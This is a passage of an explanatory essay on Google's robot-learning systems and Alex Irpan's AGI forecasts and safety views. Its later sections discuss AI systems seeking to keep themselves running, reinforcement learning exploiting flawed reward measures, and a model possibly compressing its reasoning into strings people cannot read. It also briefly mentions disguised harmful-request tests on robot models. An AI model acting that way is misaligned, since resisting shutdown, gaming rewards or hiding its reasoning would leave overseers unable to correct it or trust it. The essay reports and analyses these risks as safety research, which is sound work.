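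The LLM's proposals made more sense than random pairings, which could produce instructions like "open keyboard". In a test of 75 tasks from each source, 83% of the LLM's unguided proposals were feasible, compared with 52% of the pairings. Among 259 proposals from ordinary scenes, 31 were unsafe or infeasible. The LLM's filter rejected only 17 of these, along with 28 acceptable proposals, and human operators refused the other 14. In scenes that the team had deliberately filled with hazards, 15% of tasks were acceptable without the rules, compared with 83% when the LLM used the rules both to propose tasks and to check them.

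Ahn and colleagues used 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months, running more than 20 at once at the peak. One person could supervise three to five mobile robots. The table shows who or what controlled the arm in the roughly 77,000 attempts.

| Control | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written picking program | 73,293 | 21% |
| Human operator | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

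The hand-written program made 95% of the attempts, so AutoRT automated the choice of tasks much more than it advanced robot control. RT-2's 4.7% is far below the 62% it had scored in unfamiliar settings a few months earlier. The team says this is because the buildings and objects differed greatly from RT-2's training data and the tasks required navigation.

The new data helped RT-1 a little. After further training on a mixture of old and new recordings, it succeeded in 3 of 24 attempts to pick objects from different heights, having failed every time before, and in 3 of 10 attempts at wiping, up from 1. These numbers are too small to show much, and the team treated them as a sanity check. The team had aimed for variety, so the new data included few examples of any one task for RT-1 to learn from.

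### What Google kept and what it replaced

By November 2026 the vision-language-action model had become Google's main approach to robot control. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a July version meant to control a robot's whole body. A successor followed on 10 November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) called it Google DeepMind's most capable model of this type. Irpan had moved to AI safety research two years earlier.

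The new model was tested in car factories in Hungary and Germany, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed, with 96% success. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or the robot's speed. If the 96% refers to single brackets, a container of ten would be filled correctly about 66% of the time (0.96^10).

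Gains on individual tasks suggest that the movements themselves have improved a good deal. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%, and at taking down a hanging mug from 29% to 75%. Success at brushing rubbish into a dustpan, a kind of tool use that RT-2 did poorly at in 2023, rose from 0% to 52%.

The factory robot still divides the work as SayCan did, with one model tracking the job and another controlling the body. Text also still links plans to actions, as in Inner Monologue's reports and AutoRT's proposals. RT-2 and AutoRT use neither SayCan's fixed list of labels nor its scoring formula. RT-2 accepts any command, and AutoRT's LLM writes its own.

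Google arguably lost something useful by moving away from SayCan's value functions, which used the camera image to estimate whether a particular attempt would work. Q-Transformer had just shown how to improve such estimates. AutoRT's LLM instead judged whether RT-2 could do a task by reading a short description of RT-2's abilities. All 936 tasks that RT-2 attempted had passed that check, and it failed at more than 95% of them. Failures perhaps mattered less in AutoRT because its purpose was to collect unusual data, but a good estimate of success still seems useful for a robot that is supposed to fetch someone a sponge.

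### General LLMs as robot operators

SayCan's other central choice, using a general LLM with no robot training, is returning in a stronger form. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola describes LLMs that operate a robot as they would a web browser or a calculator, and he cites SayCan as an early example of this research. He writes that for years many people accepted LLMs as high-level planners but thought they were too slow, and understood space and physics too poorly, to control a robot fully. He thinks those limits are "starting to melt away" with models such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra.

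His main point is that robot intelligence could spread quickly. A company that builds a specialised controller has to adapt it to each type of robot, but a general LLM runs on remote servers and could operate any connected machine whose software gives it access to the sensors and motors. The LLM would then use whatever commands the machine accepts in place of SayCan's list of skills, and an upgrade to the LLM could improve many kinds of robot at once.

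Isola bases this on recent demonstrations, which he calls "tantalizing", but he grants that LLMs still control robots far less well than dedicated systems do. LLMs also take a long time between commands. RT-2 had a milder delay in 2023, when it ran on remote servers and issued one to three commands a second. An LLM that reasons at length before acting will be slower, which matters little when a robot is sorting objects on a table but is a serious problem if it has to catch a falling one.

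SayCan's short list of skills protected against misunderstandings, and wider access would also remove that protection. Isola notes that the connection could be vulnerable to hackers. Google DeepMind has begun testing for one form of attack, using hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that DeepMind's general model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2.

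## How Irpan's view of language models and general AI developed

In 2024, less than two years after SayCan, Irpan put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028 at 10%. SayCan probably did not change his mind, even though he had seen an LLM with no robot training plan for a robot. He had already brought his forecast forward in an August 2020 post, before the work on SayCan began, and he gave many of the same reasons there.

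### The forecast before SayCan

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95%+) economically valuable work. He used the same definition in 2024. The table gives his forecasts, including one from 2015 that he recalled in the 2020 post.

| Chance of AGI | 2015 | August 2020 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 | by 2028 |
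| 25% | not given | not given | by 2035 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 | by 2070 |

In 2020 Irpan said that the years came from a gut feeling, so the direction of each change matters more than its size. The 50% date has moved only once, by five years, before SayCan. In 2024 he moved only the 10% date. The gap between the 10% and 90% dates grew from 25 years to 35 and then to 42, so he was becoming less certain as well as more open to general AI arriving early.

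One of his reasons in 2020 was that researchers underestimate how much their tools will improve. Better computer vision had driven many of the advances in robot learning, his own field. Small improvements also multiply, so if ten parts of the research process each get 1.26 times better, the combined gain is about tenfold (1.26^10 ≈ 10).

He had also expected data labelling to hold AI back. In 2015 most successful systems learned from examples that people had labelled by hand, and he worked out from the available research that a model ten times larger would need 4 to 50 times as much data. But GPT-3 learned from web text that nobody had checked sentence by sentence. Irpan thought this kind of learning was still far from good enough, but closer than he had expected.

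Irpan raised his estimate of how much progress comes from computing power, rather than better algorithms, from 50% to 65%. This led him to expect general AI sooner, because worldwide consumer demand pays for faster chips, while new ideas depend on a much smaller community of researchers.

Irpan's 2020 post already contained two ideas that look like lessons from SayCan. He called language "an incredibly flexible input space", and he saw early signs of a "Do What I Mean" interface in GPT-3's ability to turn a description into code. He also doubted that intelligence depended on senses such as touch and taste. He wrongly predicted that giving a next-word predictor any notion of intent would be very difficult.

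### SayCan among the results of April 2022

When Irpan wrote about SayCan in April 2022, he also discussed three other systems. Chinchilla was a DeepMind LLM with 70 billion parameters that outperformed a model four times its size because it had trained on far more text. PaLM, the LLM that SayCan later adopted, had improved abruptly on some tasks as it grew. Irpan could see why someone might have expected progress in general, but not how anyone could have predicted an abrupt improvement on English proverbs in particular. DALL-E 2 was OpenAI's image generator, which could also edit a picture from a written description.

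He took these results as a sign that people would come to instruct most AI systems in ordinary language. Language had let humans share complex ideas quickly, and he thought computers that learn what to do from language could bring a change of similar size. He expected people to give such systems more agency, as long as they could convince themselves that they understood the systems. "I don't think anyone actually understands how these systems work," he wrote. Researchers were testing the models from outside and recording what happened, which gets harder as a model can do more.

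The post contains no date for AGI. SayCan extended the "do what I mean" idea from code to a robot that moves objects around a kitchen. Irpan's main takeaway from it was that LLMs are "pretty good", which probably strengthened a view he already held. His warning about agency was newer, though he based it on analyses of LLMs in general, not on any problem with SayCan.

### Why he moved the 10% date to 2028

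In January 2024, Irpan compared two broad possibilities. Either larger models and more data would be enough to reach AGI, or scaling would stop working and researchers would need ideas far from current methods, which would take a long time to find. He thought the evidence increasingly favoured the first. He moved the 10% date seven years earlier because AGI might not take long if scaling kept working. He left the 50% and 90% dates unchanged, since scaling could still stop working and the wait could then be long.

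Irpan again raised his estimate of computing's share of progress, to 80%, partly because of instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. This tuning had made a model with 1.5 billion parameters more useful than an untuned one with 175 billion. A next-word predictor could therefore learn, with the same basic training method, to act as though it followed a user's intent. Irpan admitted he had been wrong to expect this to be hard.

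The other large change was the commercial growth of AI. In 2020, Irpan had tried to imagine the quickest plausible route to AGI, to see whether he could dismiss it. In that scenario, an AI product becomes useful enough to sell, the revenue pays for more hardware and larger models, and researchers converge on the few methods that benefit from scale. He thought too many things had to go right. He later wrote that "everything I thought was unlikely came true." By 2024, ChatGPT had paying customers and many competitors, and investors were spending billions on chips and researchers.

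The argument is weakest on data. AI companies had already used much of the public internet, and Irpan did not think that collecting more by hand would be enough. He expected models to generate their own training data, much as game-playing programs improve by playing against copies of themselves. But he remembered that self-play had worked under narrow conditions, with a game-like world, a clear score, easy restarts and play faster than real time. He conceded that his forecast relied heavily on generated data, and that the gains from it might diminish.

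Another objection is that progress had been unusually fast because researchers were combining good ideas that already existed, and that they would soon run out of combinations to try. Irpan agreed that fewer remained in 2024 than in 2020, but replied that nobody can tell when the next set will appear, so the objection gives little guidance on timing. His reply is fair, but it also means the rapid progress from 2020 to 2024 is weaker evidence about the following years than it seems.

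Irpan doesn't mention SayCan in the post, though he discusses Q-Transformer, AutoRT and GraspGAN, an early project of his that used generated images to train robots. SayCan may still have influenced him, but the reasons he gave for the new forecast don't depend on it.

### Does AGI need physical data?

Irpan's definition of AGI requires AI to be able to do 95% of human work. This includes physical work, since much more than 5% of what people are paid for involves handling things. Progress is supposed to come from scaling up data, but very little of the available data records physical action. Sceptics can therefore argue that scaling should stall before AI reaches 95%.

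Irpan did not think that intelligence itself required data from a body, but he thought that performing well at real tasks probably did. He argued that models could generate more data from the limited amount recorded so far. He said that he had co-led AutoRT partly to get more physical data, because he would "much rather have a dumb physical assistant than a superintelligent software assistant", which he found more worrying.

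AutoRT only weakly supports this answer. An LLM chose the tasks, but the robots still had to attempt them one at a time, and the extra recordings improved RT-1 only slightly. Generated video of robots at work might be cheaper, but someone would still have to check that the movements work on a real robot.

The definition also makes the forecast stronger than it looks. If AGI must be able to do nearly all paid work, a 10% chance of AGI by 2028 implies at least a 10% chance that AI will be able to do most physical jobs by then.

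### Robotics problems in software

In a July 2024 essay, Irpan recalled someone at a machine-learning conference who would have shut robotics down because it progressed too slowly. He agreed that it was slow, but argued that its hard problems come from dealing with reality, not only from hardware, and that LLMs would face them too. A robot sees its surroundings imperfectly, its actions do not always have the intended effect, and people keep changing things around it. Software that searches the web or spends money has similar problems.

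One of his examples came from people who work with LLMs, who complained that they could no longer reproduce a well-known mistake by the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot had insisted on a wrong release date for a film, but now it kept finding news articles about itself and correcting its answer. Tests are difficult to repeat when a chatbot's search results include coverage of its past behaviour.

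He also pointed to game-playing programs that were superhuman in ordinary play but had serious weaknesses. Researchers used an automated search to find a strategy that beat strong Go programs. A Go expert on the team learned it and won more than 90% of games against a leading program without a computer's help. Irpan noted that the programs' designers had not made robustness a main goal, but a Go board is also far simpler than an office or the internet. The example shows that high average skill can hide a weakness that an opponent can exploit at will.

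Irpan's main worry was evaluation. People can learn little from a polished demonstration about how a system will behave elsewhere, but sometimes the system really is good enough, and society has to recognise when it is. He expected roboticists to be ahead of others in evaluation because they had struggled for years with expensive, unreliable tests.

A month later Irpan predicted that software agents would work before general-purpose robots did, however robotics progressed. Eric Jang, his co-author on BC-Z and SayCan, had made nearly the same comparison that March but reached a different conclusion. Jang had left Google to lead AI at 1X, a humanoid robot company. He listed problems that LLM developers and roboticists share, such as storing and searching large datasets, knowing when a model is likely to fail, and foreseeing the consequences of an action. If the engineering problems are the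 same, he argued, "disembodied AGI and robotic AGI happen at roughly the same time". He also thought the hardware was ready and the necessary research had already appeared.

Both fields share these problems but may not solve them at the same speed. Developers can run thousands of copies of a software agent in parallel and reset them after each failure, while AutoRT's robots had to make every attempt in real time. Jang himself notes that the fields also differ in data, since roboticists have more video than they can easily process and LLM developers are short of text.

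Events since 2024 fit Irpan's order better. By late 2026 software agents could complete much professional freelance work, while Google's newest robot model succeeded about half the time at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. But Jang was writing about AGI, and neither kind exists yet. If general LLMs learn to operate robots as well as they operate web browsers, as Isola expects, robots could soon catch up.

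### The move to AI safety

Irpan wrote that he changed jobs partly because he wanted to do something different, and that he had first considered a move about three years earlier, before SayCan came out. Helping to write a large puzzle competition at MIT then took up most of his spare time. He had also always cared more about how agents choose actions than about robots. Reinforcement learning interested him most because it could exceed human ability, but robots were not yet close to the point where that mattered. Working on software agents seemed a better way to pursue the same interest.

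Irpan's case for working on safety begins with familiar engineering problems. A system may optimise something other than what its designers want, because the real goal is hard to specify or a substitute is easier to train on. It may also fail in a situation nobody thought to test. Developers deal with this by watching the system closely and checking examples by hand. Irpan doubted that such checks would work on output too sophisticated for people to judge, or on millions of items a second. He also thought that a sufficiently capable system could develop a tendency to keep itself running even if nobody trained it to, because most goals are easier to achieve that way. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

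Irpan once believed that releasing AI products in low-stakes settings was best for safety, because developers would learn from mistakes that did little harm. After ChatGPT he became less optimistic, because companies fix the problems that drive customers away but can make money without fixing harder ones. He also thought AI could transform society before it reached AGI, since a company that can afford to train a model can afford to run very many copies of it.

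Irpan estimated the chance of catastrophe at around 2%. He reached this figure by asking how likely transformative AI is by a given date, how likely it is to develop goals, how likely those goals are to involve seeking power, and how likely the attempt is to succeed. He did not publish his individual answers. If those four were the only steps, a probability of 38% for each would give 0.38^4, or about 2%, and 50% for each would give about 6%, so fairly small changes in each judgement can triple the estimate. Irpan concluded only that a 2% risk of disaster was large enough to deserve attention.

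### More reinforcement learning, and no newer dates

In *late o1 thoughts*, Irpan (2024) discussed an OpenAI model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which gave developers another use for computing power. He cited a study of the board game Hex in which 15 times more computing during play could replace ten times more during training. Because one move uses so little computing compared with a training run, he likened the choice to paying an extra cent per use instead of a million dollars for training. He suspected that the tradeoff would be several orders of magnitude worse on messier problems, but still thought it worth trying.

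The same development worried him as a safety researcher. He imagined two equally capable AGI systems, one trained mainly on human examples and the other mainly by reinforcement learning. He guessed that the first was 5 to 50 times more likely to be aligned, meaning its aims would match what people want. Text that imitates people gives supervisors some idea of how a system reaches its decisions, while reinforcement learning is very good at finding flaws in the measure of success its designers choose.

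Users had noticed stray Chinese and Sanskrit in the summaries of o1's reasoning. Irpan speculated that the pressure to finish within a limited budget was causing the model to compress its reasoning into strings people could not read. He raised this concern despite having favoured reinforcement learning throughout his robotics career.

Irpan gave no new AGI dates in that post or in his August 2025 anniversary post, which was mostly about blogging and video games. In March 2026, he explained in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (2026) why he had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the US government. He opposed fully autonomous weapons altogether, and added that AI was not reliable enough for them anyway. That August, in *eleven years* (2026), he saw no obvious sign of AI slowing down and wrote that "model misbehavior does not feel handled". His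 last known forecast with dates is from January 2024.

### The 2028 figure in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests part of what Irpan meant by AGI. AI agents attempt real paid freelance projects, and their score is the share of results that evaluators judge at least as good as a human professional's. At launch, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

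This is a very large rise in 13 months, and it makes an early date more believable than it was in January 2024. But a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI is nearly halfway to Irpan's 95%, because the index includes only projects that a person can do remotely. It leaves out nursing, cooking, building and most other work that needs hands. If remote work made up half of all economically valuable work, for example, a perfect score would still cover only about half of what the definition requires. A freelance project also has a clear end product, whereas many jobs involve continuing responsibility for people or equipment. The projects that agents still fail are probably harder than the ones they now complete, so the next 40 points may take longer.

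On Irpan's definition, AGI by 2028 would require robots to improve about as dramatically as software agents have. He gave it only a 10% chance, with the other 90% covering a later date or no AGI at all. If 2028 passes without AGI, his figures imply a chance of about 17% that it will arrive by 2035, because 15 of the remaining 90 percentage points fall in those seven years.
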